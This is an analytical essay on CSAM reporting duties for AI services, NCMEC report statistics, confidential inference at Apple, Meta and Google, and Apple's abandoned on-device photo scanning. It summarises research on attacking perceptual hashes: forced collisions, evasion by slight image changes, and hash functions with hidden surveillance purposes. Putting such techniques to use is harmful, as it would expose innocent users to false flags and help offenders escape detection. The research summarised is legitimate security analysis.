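All of this assumes that chatbot users have some constitutional privacy protection. People generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily hand to a company, though the Supreme Court has limited that rule for phone location records. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026) found no federal ruling on whether chat histories keep their protection. If they don't, the constitutional objection to compulsory scanning is much weaker for chatbots than for email.

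### Does an AI service count as a "provider"?

Section 2258E defines a provider as an electronic communication service or a remote computing service. Both terms come from the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 privacy law. An electronic communication service lets people send or receive electronic communications. A remote computing service, in the words of the U.S. Code, offers the public "computer storage or processing services" over a communications network. Pervaiz (2026) traces how these definitions still largely determine which companies' data governments can reach.

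On a plain reading, a cloud AI service fits. It takes a prompt over the internet, processes it and usually stores the conversation. One could object that Congress had messages between people in mind, while a chatbot's user is writing to a machine. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026), Riana Pfefferkorn, who studies surveillance law at Stanford, responds that American courts have for more than twenty years treated the traffic between a browser and a website's server as electronic communications, even with no human at the other end. *From Prompt to Production*, an article in a Colorado lawyers' journal, similarly concludes that chat platforms "may very well qualify" as both kinds of service, because they transmit messages and also keep a history of them.

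The government seems to agree that the definition covers AI companies. When Homeland Security investigators wanted a ChatGPT user's records in 2025, they applied for a warrant under the Stored Communications Act. Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have copied the wording from an old email warrant. Still, AI companies have little to gain from disputing that they are covered, because the definition that requires them to report abuse material also requires the police to get a warrant for their users' chats. OpenAI's public policy is to require one.

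The definition also covers third-party hosts, since a company like AWS processes data for the public when it runs another developer's model. It probably also covers a repository that stores uploaded files for the public. It does not cover a model running entirely on someone's own phone or computer, because nobody is processing anything for that person over a network.

Congress has not settled these questions. The U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee sent the *STOP CSAM Act of 2025* (2025) to the full Senate. Its stated aim is to support victims and make technology companies more accountable and transparent. Senators Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin proposed a new version, the *STOP CSAM Act of 2026* (2026), as an amendment to a defence bill.

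### An upload, step by step

No American law required the detection systems that the large AI companies now run. OpenAI has described its own in some detail. For example, someone might upload an abusive picture to ChatGPT and ask for a description of it.

OpenAI first compares the picture's hash with hashes of images its child-safety team has flagged and with a library Thorn has vetted. NCMEC also offers companies a hash list, and its analysts review each file at least three times before adding it. By the end of 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, 78 companies had access to more than 12.1 million hashes.

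If no hash matches, Thorn's classifier scores the picture. Other classifiers check the conversation, because an image filter would not catch a request made in words. When a classifier flags something, one of a small group of trained employees reviews it. OpenAI's 2026 paper recommends that other companies also use software to find and rank cases and have a person decide which to report.

The paper also lists what the police need from a report: who the user is, what the file or prompt contained, where the user seems to be and when it happened. OpenAI wants companies to combine everything about one user or incident into one report, and to mark images as AI-generated, suspected or unknown. OpenAI bans the user's account at once. If its staff see signs of continuing abuse, they investigate further and send NCMEC supplemental reports. NCMEC reviews the reports and passes them to the police.

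The process works less well when the upload comes through another company's app. OpenAI sees only the app's account and perhaps an identifier for the person using it. OpenAI advises app makers to scramble that identifier to protect privacy. It tells the app maker about the offending user and cuts off apps that let a pattern of abuse continue. The app maker knows more about the person, and if it offers its service to the public, it probably has its own reporting duty. OpenAI tells these app makers to register with NCMEC in advance.

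OpenAI says it cannot test these safeguards as thoroughly as it would like. Possessing CSAM is illegal even for testing, so the company cannot legally use such images, including simulated ones, to attack its own models.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports (Anthropic, 2026). Hash matches produced 12,614 of them, the classifier for new material produced 2,018, and 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar dangers. (These categories leave about 250 reports unexplained.) More than four in five reports therefore concerned copies of images already on a list, which users had brought to the service. We can learn little from these numbers about what people try to make with Claude, and they cover only Anthropic's own services. The partner companies that also sell access to Claude do their own screening, and Anthropic's total excludes whatever they report.

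### The 2025 figures

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing 61.8 million images, videos and other files. Companies sent all but about 170,000 of the reports. Reports with some link to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

The link varies widely. DeLaune (2025), NCMEC's president, told senators about people who have a chatbot pretend to be a child in sexual conversations, ask for advice on grooming, or generate images. The total also includes reports about training data, which made up most of it in 2025. Amazon AI Services sent 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports, all with "no actionable information", according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC divides the rest as follows.

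| What the report concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Other abuse material found in AI training data | more than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | more than 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it by uploading a file with a text prompt | more than 30,000 |
| Users applying AI to an abuse file, with no text prompt included | more than 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | more than 3,000 |
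| Some link to AI, but too little information to say what | more than 133,000 |

These categories add up to about 330,000, while subtracting Amazon's reports from the total leaves about 400,000. NCMEC does not explain the difference.

NCMEC's annual report adds up the second, third and fourth rows and calls the total 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI-made abuse material. That description is doubtful for the fourth row, which makes up four-fifths of the total. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* describes the users in that row as using AI "to engage or alter" a file, and OpenAI has described people who upload an existing abuse image only to have the model describe it. Those people have committed a serious crime but have not necessarily tried to make a new image. The row with 7,000 reports is the clearest evidence of people making or holding generated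 images.

A small count can still represent serious harm. NCMEC knows of more than 275 children whom offenders directly victimised with AI-generated material in 2024 and 2025, and in many of these cases the offender was someone in the child's life.

### Amazon's million reports

In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of that year, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The newspaper presented them as a flood of AI-generated images, and other journalists and a press release for a Senate bill did the same. Pfefferkorn doubted this interpretation because she and a colleague had already learned from interviews that companies meant different things when they ticked the "Generative AI" box on NCMEC's form.

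Bloomberg's reporters found the explanation in January 2026. Amazon had been checking the data it collected to train its own models against hashes of known abuse material, and it reported every match. None of its reports concerned an AI-generated image. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, pointed out that at least 78% of the reports behind the headlines therefore did not involve AI-generated abuse material. She blamed both Amazon, for submitting reports without useful detail, and the form, which used the same box for an old photograph in a training set and a new synthetic one. NCMEC had known for about a year that companies used the box inconsistently.

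NCMEC replied that it was rebuilding the reporting system to allow clearer reports, but that any system depends on what companies choose to enter. Amazon's reports contained neither the file nor its hash. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data*, which reprints the Bloomberg story, Amazon said it took the data from external sources and lacked the details that would make a report actionable. It also said it had deliberately set a loose threshold for matches, which produced many false positives. NCMEC said it had learned of the false positives only the week before.

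Amazon has since had people check the matches. Of 1,098,047 reports about training data, it now counts 4,376 as confirmed abuse material and 99.60% as false positives, which it says it has retracted. It has also given NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed files, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier statement that it lacked the data for an actionable report.

Amazon's software wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand of the billions of files it scanned, but real abuse material was far rarer still, so almost every match was wrong. By contrast, employees at Amazon Photos, the company's photo-storage service, verify each match. The service reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts, so investigators had an account to start from.

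The law gives companies some reason to over-report. A provider risks a large fine for failing to report what it knows, it has broad immunity for what it reports, and nothing in section 2258A penalises a mistaken report. It is doubtful that the law required Amazon's reports, because a match that is wrong 996 times in 1,000 hardly gives a provider actual knowledge of an apparent crime.

NCMEC's published totals for 2025 still include the reports that Amazon retracted. Without them, the total would have fallen slightly, from 20.5 million in 2024 to about 20.2 million, instead of rising. The longer trend is also hard to interpret. Souras, who testified to Congress for NCMEC, said the total dropped from 36.2 million in 2023 after Meta began bundling related reports in March 2024.

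Other AI companies have sent reports that were hard to use. NCMEC names twelve companies that each made at least 100 reports in 2025, more than half of which lacked the information needed to tell where the offence took place. The list includes Amazon AI Services, xAI and Character Technologies, the chatbot company in the *Garcia* case. NCMEC saw significant improvements from Amazon and xAI in early 2026.

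### Comparing cloud use with local use

A rise in reports may come from more abuse, better detection or a change in the law. Platforms filed 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, after the REPORT Act made them compulsory. NCMEC attributes the increase to the new duty.

Anthropic's numbers have also grown along with its tools. It reported 859 images in the year to March 2025, when it had hash matching but no tool for detecting new material. It reported 5,005 pieces of content in the second half of 2025 and 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, by which time it was also running a classifier. The units differ, so the increase can't be measured exactly, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of it reflects worse behaviour by users.

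A picture made at home with an open-weight model enters the statistics only if its maker later sends it through a service that scans, or if a member of the public reports it. A social network might then file the report without knowing that the image is synthetic. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 files in CyberTipline reports as AI-generated, while the companies that sent reports had marked only about 11,000. In Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act*, Pfefferkorn recounts that NCMEC employees described the same problem in interviews with her and her co-author.

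Those 158,000 files are probably the best trace of local use in the public data. But they also include images made on cloud services, and a reviewer who recognises a synthetic image usually can't tell which model made it or on whose computer. The gap between 158,000 and 11,000 still shows that companies' own labels greatly understate how much generated material is circulating.

CyberTipline reports would show abundant misuse in the cloud and almost none on home computers, because only the cloud has someone watching. The same distortion affects comparisons between cloud services. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report, but only about 300 sent reports in 2025, and five of them sent more than three-quarters of all company reports. A company hosting open-weight models may have reported nothing because it had no users who misused them, or because it never scanned for misuse, which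 American law does not require.

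## What if the provider runs the model but cannot see the data?

A company that runs a model on ordinary servers can start reading its users' requests at any time. To prevent this, Apple, Google and Meta have each built a service that runs large models in data centres, on servers designed so that the company's own staff cannot read what users send. Engineers call this confidential inference.

Ordinary encryption lets WhatsApp's servers deliver a message without being able to read it, but it is not enough for a model, which has to compute on the actual words. Cryptographers have methods for computing on data that stays encrypted. But according to *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Google's service by the security firm NCC Group, inference needs millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks those methods can handle.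 Some server therefore has to decrypt the request, and the design has to ensure that only a server sealed off from the provider can.

### How a request reaches a sealed server

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the company's design in 2024, gives the clearest account of the steps. An iPhone handles light tasks itself and sends heavier ones to Apple's servers. Before sending anything, the phone proves to Apple that it is a genuine Apple device and receives a credential. Apple signs the credential without seeing its contents, so it can later recognise its own signature but cannot tell which phone the credential went to. Each request then carries a single-use token and passes through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.

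Apple's load balancer, which distributes requests, offers the phone a small group of servers. Each server sends a cryptographic hash of the software it runs, called a measurement, with a signature that the phone can trace to the server's hardware. The phone looks for the same measurement in a public log of Apple's software releases and sends nothing if there is no match. If there is a match, it encrypts the request with those servers' public keys, so no other machine in the data centre can decrypt it. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. It has no remote login for staff and no general-purpose log, and it discards the key to its own storage every time it restarts.

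The measurement makes the promise checkable. If Apple added code that copied prompts, the hash would change, and phones would not connect until Apple entered the altered version in the log. Researchers could then inspect that version, though they might have to wait, because Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish each release. An early outside review, Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), added that the promise to keep no data can hold only while Apple uses the servers for inference, because training a model on users' data would retain it.

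### Who checks the software

Meta built a similar system so that WhatsApp users could ask an AI model to summarise their unread messages without showing them to Meta. *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes how the phone checks a report signed by the server's AMD chip. The report must include a new random number that the phone sends with each connection, so nobody can reuse an old report. Cloudflare keeps the log of approved software and Fastly runs the relay. Meta lets eligible researchers inspect its code, but it keeps the models and their standing instructions private. The log contains only hashes of these, which can prove that a model has changed but not show what it does.

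NCC Group spent 115 working days reviewing the first version of this service. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli et al., 2025) lists 21 weaknesses, 16 of which Meta had fixed by the end of the review. One of the fixed weaknesses was that WhatsApp fetched part of its encryption set-up from Meta's own servers, so Meta could have sent a chosen user a malicious version. Fastly now distributes that part. The auditors concluded that users still have to trust Meta not to hide anything harmful in the closed parts, and not to collude with Cloudflare or Fastly.

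Google's *Private AI Compute* supports features on its Pixel phones, such as summarising recordings in more languages. When NCC Group audited it in 2025, the phone encrypted the request to a Google key built into its software, without checking the server's measurement. One Google system held the matching private key and would decrypt only for a server that another Google system had approved. Anderson and colleagues found that this gives strong protection against a rogue employee, who could not get past all these systems alone. Google as an organisation could still expose the data, for example by approving a modified server that sent copies elsewhere. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the evidence that its servers present, partly to reduce the risk of an undetectable change.

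The auditors thought Google would unavoidably keep some ability to see the data, because whoever designs the chip that does the computing could build in a leak. The same reasoning applies to Apple, which uses its own chips. "Cannot see" therefore means that the company would have to change its hardware or software before it could see the data. Apple and Meta have set up their systems so that a software change would probably leave a public trace. Google had done less of this by late 2025.

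### What the operator can still do

All three companies can refuse service. *Too Private to Tell* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates from tests that Apple allows each user several million tokens a day, then issues no more credentials until roughly the next day. The paper also reports that Apple's sealed servers check a second, longer-lived credential on every request. Apple's documentation mentions this check as a possible future defence against abuse, but by default the software ignored failed checks. Apple could presumably start enforcing the check by changing its settings. Meta uses its own anonymous credentials to limit how often people use its service, and would consider switching off the whole system if it found a security flaw it could not repair.

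A provider that cannot see the data can still change the model. Meta's servers load a new version once its hash is in the log. Meta publishes a signed list of withdrawn versions every three hours, and each list expires after a day, so it should be able to remove a faulty model for everyone within about a day.

A sealed server can filter content too. Google's checks each reply against company policy and looks for copyrighted material before sending it. In Meta's, a second model called the Output Guard checks whether a summary meets Meta's standards. Meta designed the system so that it can block a request without Meta knowing. The system hides even the amount of traffic between the main service and any classifier, because a change in volume might reveal the classifier's decision.

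A sealed service cannot connect a bad request to a person. An ordinary cloud provider can ban an account after a violation, but Meta does not know which account sent the request that its filter stopped. The phone resends the earlier part of a conversation with each new message, so a filter can judge the conversation as a whole, but the server keeps nothing that would link it to the same person's conversation the day before.

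Some information gets out when Meta's model searches the web, because it sends the query in plain text through Meta's ordinary systems to a search engine. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, does not attach the user's identity, and lets users turn searching off. But a query can still reveal a good deal about the user's question.

### Promising not to keep the data

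Under zero data retention, the provider's servers process requests in readable form, and the provider promises by contract to keep nothing afterwards. Customers have to trust that promise because, as Apple argued when it introduced its own system, outsiders generally cannot verify that a cloud service keeps no logs, and a routine software update could start logging by accident. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI has never offered zero data retention on consumer ChatGPT plans.

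The exceptions that OpenAI and AWS make for CSAM are partly their own choice. OpenAI says it makes its exception because it has a legal duty to report CSAM, but that duty covers only what a provider knows about, and OpenAI knows about this material because it chose to keep looking for it.

Anthropic has moved away from zero retention for its strongest models. In an August 2026 risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the company said it expected its 30-day retention rule to be unpopular and possibly lose it business, but considered the rule essential for catching attacks that "span multiple requests". An attacker might ask about a software flaw in one conversation and about evading security tools in another, and neither would look suspicious alone. OpenAI hopes automated comparison can find such patterns without giving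 its staff access to the text.

Users of the same cloud host can get quite different privacy because model developers have different policies. AWS applies the 30-day rule to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, but eligible customers can ask it for full zero retention on OpenAI's closed models.

A court order would also affect zero retention and confidential inference differently. A provider that has only promised to delete data could start keeping one customer's requests the next day. Apple and Meta have designed their confidential inference systems so that nobody can single out one user without compromising the system far more widely, and complying would probably mean rebuilding it for everyone.

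### Duties that depend on knowledge

Suppose someone uploads an abusive image to a sealed service, and a filter inside refuses to process it. The server deletes the image, and nobody at the company learns that it existed. The American duty to report requires actual knowledge, so it would probably never arise. The EU's rules for hosts would also have little to apply to, since the server has stored nothing.

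A prosecutor could reply that the filter belongs to the company, so the company knows whatever the filter detects. The judge in *Bouck v. Meta* was sceptical of Meta's argument that software, not a person, had reviewed fraudulent advertisements. But that case is only partly comparable, because Meta had chosen to rely on that software to decide which advertisements to run. If the filter's result never leaves a sealed server, the company cannot learn from it which user or file was involved, so it has no useful report to make.

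Meta's most ambitious use of the technology, Incognito Chat, initially avoided much of this problem. Meta launched this chatbot mode on 13 May 2026 and says it cannot read the conversations. According to *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* (Jungco, 2026), the mode accepted only text at first, whereas the American reporting duty mostly concerns pictures and videos. But the October version of Meta's security document includes calls and media among the communications that Private Processing may handle.

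Other duties do not depend on seeing the data. A company can test its chatbot before release, decide which requests the model refuses, and warn users about its limits. The claims in *Garcia* concerned how Character Technologies designed its chatbot, and did not require proof that an employee had read the son's conversations. Product liability also concerns defects in what a company supplies. Blocking the provider's own access to the data creates a new obligation of sorts. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* promises that "not even Meta" can read these chats, and consumer-protection authorities could pursue the company if that turned out to be false.

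Such a claim would be harder to prove, however. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told the BBC that the design risked leaving nobody accountable for the chatbot's answers, MyJoyOnline reported. Families have brought wrongful-death suits against several AI companies. If a user came to harm after an Incognito Chat, the family might have a valid claim about the design but no transcript to support it, and Meta would have none for its defense.

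Some evidence would remain. Lawyers could put similar questions to the chatbot, much as a journalist in *Bouck* tested Meta's advertising tool. The public log could also help establish which version of the model was in use that day, if Meta had kept a copy to compare with the hash.

### Deliberate blindness

A stronger version of the objection is that a company that earns money from a chatbot, but has arranged never to learn what harm the chatbot does, should not benefit from its own ignorance. American law has a doctrine for this, which the Supreme Court applied in a patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). It treats people as knowing a fact if they believed it highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it.

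The doctrine fits confidential inference poorly. Meta deliberately built a system it cannot see into, and it surely expects some users to misuse it. But it has no reason to think misuse is highly probable in any particular conversation, and a reporting duty concerns particular facts. Congress has also said that providers need not search for abuse material, so it would be odd to punish a company for making such a search impossible.

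Privacy is also a real reason to build such a system. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, said people wanted AI's help with personal matters but felt uncomfortable telling a company about them. Woodward himself thought questions to an AI should stay private. The privacy argument is strongest for summaries of WhatsApp messages. Meta could not read those messages before it offered summaries, so sealing the server preserves an existing protection without hiding anything Meta used to see.

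Incognito Chat is harder to defend on that ground, since Meta can read conversations with its ordinary chatbot and, as Quartz (2026) reported, may train models on them. With Incognito Chat, Meta has given up that access. It has kept the safeguards that work without it, and the chatbot still declines or redirects some questions. Those safeguards may be adequate for advice about loans or health, but they are less effective against the attacks that worry Anthropic, which can be detected only by comparing several conversations.

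Apple has since separated control of the model from ownership of the servers as well. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published in 2026, describes extending its system to Google's data centres, where Apple's most demanding new models run on Nvidia chips. Google owns the machines, but Apple's devices will send data only to software that Apple has approved. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer. With those in place, neither Google, which hosts the inference, nor Apple, which controls the software, would be able to read the requests, so only the user could see the data.

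## How does scanning on the user's device work, and why did Apple drop it?

Sealed servers stop a company from reading its customers' data, and so from noticing abuse images in it. In August 2021 Apple announced, but never launched, a system that it thought would avoid this trade-off for photos. Each iPhone would have compared its owner's photos with a list of known CSAM, and Apple would have learned about the matches only if an account had many of them.

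Apple planned to scan only photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos, its online photo storage, so turning that service off would also have turned off the scanning. Other companies scan photos already on their servers. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) argued that scanning on servers puts every user's privacy at risk, because the company's systems go through all the photos to find a few illegal ones.

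### From the list to the report

Apple (2021) explained in a security review of the plan that it could not compile the list itself because it may not legally hold the images. NCMEC and similar bodies abroad would instead compute the hashes and send them to Apple. Apple would keep a hash only if at least two organisations under different governments had supplied it, so that no single government could add a picture it disliked.

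Apple would then build the same list into the operating system of every iPhone worldwide. It did not want phone owners to read the list, since an offender could use it to find out which pictures would escape detection. Educated Guesswork, a blog by the security engineer Eric Rescorla, describes how Apple "blinds" each hash by scrambling it with a key that only Apple holds.

The phone therefore has to compare a photo with a list it cannot read, without learning whether the photo matches. Apple used a version of private set intersection, a method that lets two parties find the items their lists share while keeping the rest hidden. Decentralized Thoughts' *The private set intersection (PSI) protocol of the Apple CSAM detection system* (2021) explains the mathematics. The protocol uses points on an elliptic curve, which can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. Multiplying a point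 by a secret number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result.

Apple picks a secret number *a* and a public starting point *G*, and publishes *a·G*. It turns each listed hash *x* into a point *H(x)* and stores *a·H(x)* in a table, at a position that depends on *x*. When a new photo has the hash *y*, the phone fetches the entry *P* at the position for *y*, picks two random numbers *b* and *c*, and computes:

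*Q = b·H(y) + c·G*

*S = b·P + c·(a·G)*

The phone encrypts some data with a key made from *S* and sends it to Apple along with *Q*. If the photo is on the list, *P* equals *a·H(y)*, so *S* works out as *a·(b·H(y) + c·G)*, which is *a·Q*. Apple knows *a*, so it can compute *S* and decrypt the data. If the photo is not on the list, *S* is a random point that Apple cannot compute. The phone does the same sums either way and cannot tell the two cases apart. (Each hash has two possible positions in the table, so the phone does all this twice.)

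Apple called the encrypted package a safety voucher. It would travel to iCloud with the photo and include a low-resolution copy, which the phone would encrypt with a second key that was the same for every photo in the account. Each voucher would carry one share of that second key. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) gives the example of a secret split into a thousand shares, any ten of which can rebuild it, while nine reveal nothing. Apple expected to set this threshold at 30 matching photos for the launch.

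Apple could still have learned how many matches a user had by counting the vouchers it could open. To hide that number, the phone would sometimes send a dummy voucher, which opens like a match but contains only noise. Suppose Apple can open 95 vouchers, of which 25 are real matches and 70 are dummies. It can't tell which are which, and 25 shares are too few to recover the second key.

Once an account passed the threshold, Apple could decrypt the low-resolution copies of the matching photos only. A second hash function on Apple's servers would check those copies against the known images again, and then an employee would look at them. If the employee confirmed that they were CSAM, Apple would close the account and report the user to NCMEC. Someone who kept 20 known abuse images in iCloud would have stayed below the threshold, so Apple would have had no actual knowledge of those images and no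 legal duty to report them.

### How often would it flag innocent people?

Apple compared 100 million ordinary photographs with NCMEC's list and found three false matches. It found none among about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults. To be safe, it assumed a much higher rate of one false match per million photos, and promised a threshold that would keep the risk of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion.

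At an error rate of one in a million, the chance that a user with 100,000 innocent photos gets at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 9.5%. If Apple had acted on single matches, it would have wrongly flagged nearly one such user in ten. The chance of 30 or more false matches is about 3 in 10^63 if the errors are independent. Under Apple's assumptions, a threshold of 30 would keep the risk of a wrongful flag near one in a trillion even for a library of about six million photos.

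The weak point is the assumption that false matches are independent, because people take many similar pictures. A parent who holds down the shutter button gets dozens of nearly identical shots, and NeuralHash is designed to give nearly identical pictures the same hash. If one shot falsely matches an entry on the list, many of the others may match it too. In the extreme case, the 100,000 photos consist of 2,500 bursts of 40 shots, and all the shots in a burst match or fail together. The chance that at least one burst matches is then about 0.25%, or 1 in 400. No real library looks quite like that, and the shots in a burst don't always share a hash. Removing exact duplicates would not help, since the shots are different files.

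False matches are also more common for some subjects than others. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found 12 falsely matching pairs of faces among 202,599 celebrity portraits, and heavy blurring raised this to 270 collisions. They found none among the same number of pictures without people. Roboflow (2021), a computer-vision company, found two falsely matching pairs among 1.43 million varied pictures, including a nail and a ski with the same hash. Roboflow thought this result was roughly in line with Apple's stated rate.

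The length of the list also matters, because each entry is another chance for a false match. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's 12 pairs came from about 20 billion possible pairs of portraits. At that rate, 100,000 portraits checked against a list of a million entries would produce about 60 false matches, twice the threshold. Real libraries would probably produce far fewer, since the celebrity portraits are mostly frontal shots with similar framing and Apple's test used NCMEC's actual list. But Apple did not say what its 100 million test photos showed or how long the list was, as Sarah Jamie Lewis objected in Open Privacy's *Revisiting First Impressions*. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many false matches a library full of faces would have produced.

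The table compares these assumptions for 100,000 innocent photos. The last row replaces the hash with a classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of the photos.

| Assumption | Expected false matches | Chance of 30 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Hash errs once in a million, errors independent | 0.1 | about 3 in 10^63 |
| Hash errs once in 10,000, errors independent | 10 | about 1 in 4 million |
| Hash errs once in a million, photos in bursts of 40 that match together | 0.1 | about 1 in 400 |
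| Classifier errs once in 1,000, errors independent | 100 | practically certain |

A 0.1% error rate would be good for a classifier, yet it would wrongly flag about 100 photos in a library of 100,000 and push almost every large account past Apple's threshold. Apple could raise the threshold to several hundred, but then it would miss most offenders. Apple planned to match known images, and the company told worried parents that the system was not looking for pictures of their own children in the bath. A company that wanted to detect newly generated images on the device would need a classifier and have to accept its errors.

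Before reporting a wrongly flagged account, Apple's system would have checked the images against a second hash and sent them to a human reviewer. The more likely harm was that a stranger at Apple would look at 30 or more private family photos, which is a real intrusion but a much smaller one than a false accusation to the police.

### Collisions made on purpose

Rescorla, in Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, found Apple's procedure fairly reasonable for accidental false matches but useless against ones that someone causes on purpose. The scanning code has to be on the phone, where anyone with enough skill can study it.

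Researchers took about two weeks to extract an early version of NeuralHash from Apple's software. According to *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), others then needed less than 48 hours to produce harmless pictures with the same hash as a chosen target. An attacker could send such pictures to someone to get that person's account flagged, or spread them widely to overwhelm the reviewers.

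Apple's defence was the second hash function, which would run only on Apple's servers. An attacker couldn't experiment with it, and Apple could replace it without updating anyone's phone. Rescorla agreed that this would help, provided Apple kept the function secret. The second function would not help against evasion, where an offender alters an illegal image slightly so that it no longer matches the list. In an experiment described by Abelson and colleagues, nearly invisible changes let 99.9% of the test images escape detection. Such attacks also work against scanning on a server, but they are easier when the attacker has a copy of the scanner to test images on. On-device scanning would therefore mostly catch people who took no precautions, though there may be many of them.

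### The case against client-side scanning

*Bugs in our Pockets* has fourteen authors, including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two of the founders of modern cryptography. They credit Apple with a serious effort by top engineers but conclude that the result was neither secure nor trustworthy. They object to client-side scanning in general, for three main reasons.

They argue first that anyone who controls the scanner can turn it to other uses. Scanning on a company's server reaches only what people upload, but a scanner on the phone can reach everything on it, and a small software change could make it report files the owner never meant to share. The experts point to Green Dam, a filter that China required on new PCs from 2009. China presented it as protection against pornography, but it also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong" and reported them to the authorities. The EU had been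 pressing for client-side scanning since 2020 and wanted it to cover terrorism as well as child abuse.

Apple replied that it had refused government demands to weaken privacy before, and that it would not "accede to any government's request to expand" the scanning. It also pointed to its rule that entries must match across lists from two organisations under different governments. Abelson and colleagues doubted both safeguards. Apple had already moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to data centres under a state-owned company's control, and had removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. They also asked what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus sent in matching lists.

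Apple could write a scanner and install it in an update at any time, so iPhone owners depend on its good faith with or without this system, as Educated Guesswork concedes. But a government can more easily demand a change to a system that already runs on a billion phones than demand that Apple invent one. Apple would also find it harder to refuse, because it could no longer say that what the government wants does not exist. Rescorla thought that extending the scan beyond iCloud would be fairly simple, since the vouchers already contained a viewable copy of each photo and Apple had done the hard part.

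The list is also secret, and the mathematics that protects photos not on it cannot show what is on it. The original images are illegal to publish, so the public has to trust the organisations that choose them. Apple offered to publish a fingerprint of the whole list, which users could compare with the one on their own phones, and to let outside auditors confirm that every entry came from two organisations. Rescorla replied that an audit would show only that two organisations wanted an image on the list. A phone could also misreport its own fingerprint. He added that a single worldwide list does not guarantee equal treatment, because Apple could include every country's entries and sort out the matches on its servers.

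The hash function could also conceal a second purpose. *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose* (Jain, Creţu and colleagues, 2023) describes a hash function trained both to find copies of known pictures and to recognise one chosen person's face. Adding a single illegal-looking picture to the list is enough to activate the second function. Because the function does not recognise faces in general, an ordinary test might not reveal it. In *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance*, Hooda (2022) altered 5% of a hash list to make the scanner watch particular places, and succeeded more than 40% of the time. Hooda also found that scanners that were better at catching altered copies of illegal images were more open to this abuse.

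Apple's answer to attacks of this kind was human review. Its employees would look at the low-resolution copies, see that they showed a person or a street rather than abuse, and file no report. A secret addition to the list would therefore achieve nothing unless somebody also pressured the reviewers. This is probably the strongest part of Apple's defence, but it relies on Apple's staff, and the plan was supposed to spare users from having to trust Apple.

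The experts also object that the scanner gives attackers new ways in. Someone who broke into the organisations that compile the list, or into Apple's update system, could reach every phone at once. The Green Dam software had flaws that let any website its users visited take over their computers. A company also has a harder time defending phones than its own servers, and many Android phones no longer receive security updates. Abelson and colleagues expected the risk to be smaller in Apple's design, because Apple's scanner would not have had free access to the whole phone.

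They also object to scanning even if the software works perfectly, because democracies limit surveillance partly by making it expensive. The average American wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020, and police need a court order for each one. A scanner on every phone would let police search everyone's files cheaply, without a warrant or a suspect.

### Apple's withdrawal

Apple postponed the launch soon after the attacks on NeuralHash appeared, and it abandoned the plan in December 2022. According to the summary in 凤凰网科技's *美国法院裁定苹果无需为iCloud用户上传内容担责，328亿美元CSAM集体诉讼被驳回* (2026), Apple later said in court papers that it wanted to avoid risks to users' security and privacy. Critics had raised similar concerns, but in 2021 Apple had presented the system as better for privacy than what other companies did.

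Around the time it dropped the plan, Apple also began offering end-to-end encryption for data in iCloud. For customers who use it, Apple can't scan photos on its servers either. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, that Apple has not disclosed what it is now used for, and that a new version seems to have been on Macs since early 2024. They tested the new version and found error rates much like those of the old one.

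### Warning the user or reporting the user

Apple announced another feature, Communication Safety, on the same day in August 2021, and many people confused the two. If a parent has turned it on, a classifier on the phone checks pictures in the Messages app on children's accounts for nudity. If it finds any, the phone blurs the picture, warns the child and asks whether to go on. In the original design, parents of children under 13 could also choose to be notified if the child went ahead after two warnings. The feature sends nothing to Apple, NCMEC or the police.

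Both features scan on the device, but their mistakes have very different consequences. If the nudity classifier wrongly flags a picture of a sand dune, the child has to tap through a warning to see it. At worst, a parent gets a notification, checks the child's phone and finds nothing wrong. Apple could therefore use a classifier with an error rate that would be intolerable if every flag led to a report. A filter that refuses some requests in an on-device photo editor can also have such an error rate.

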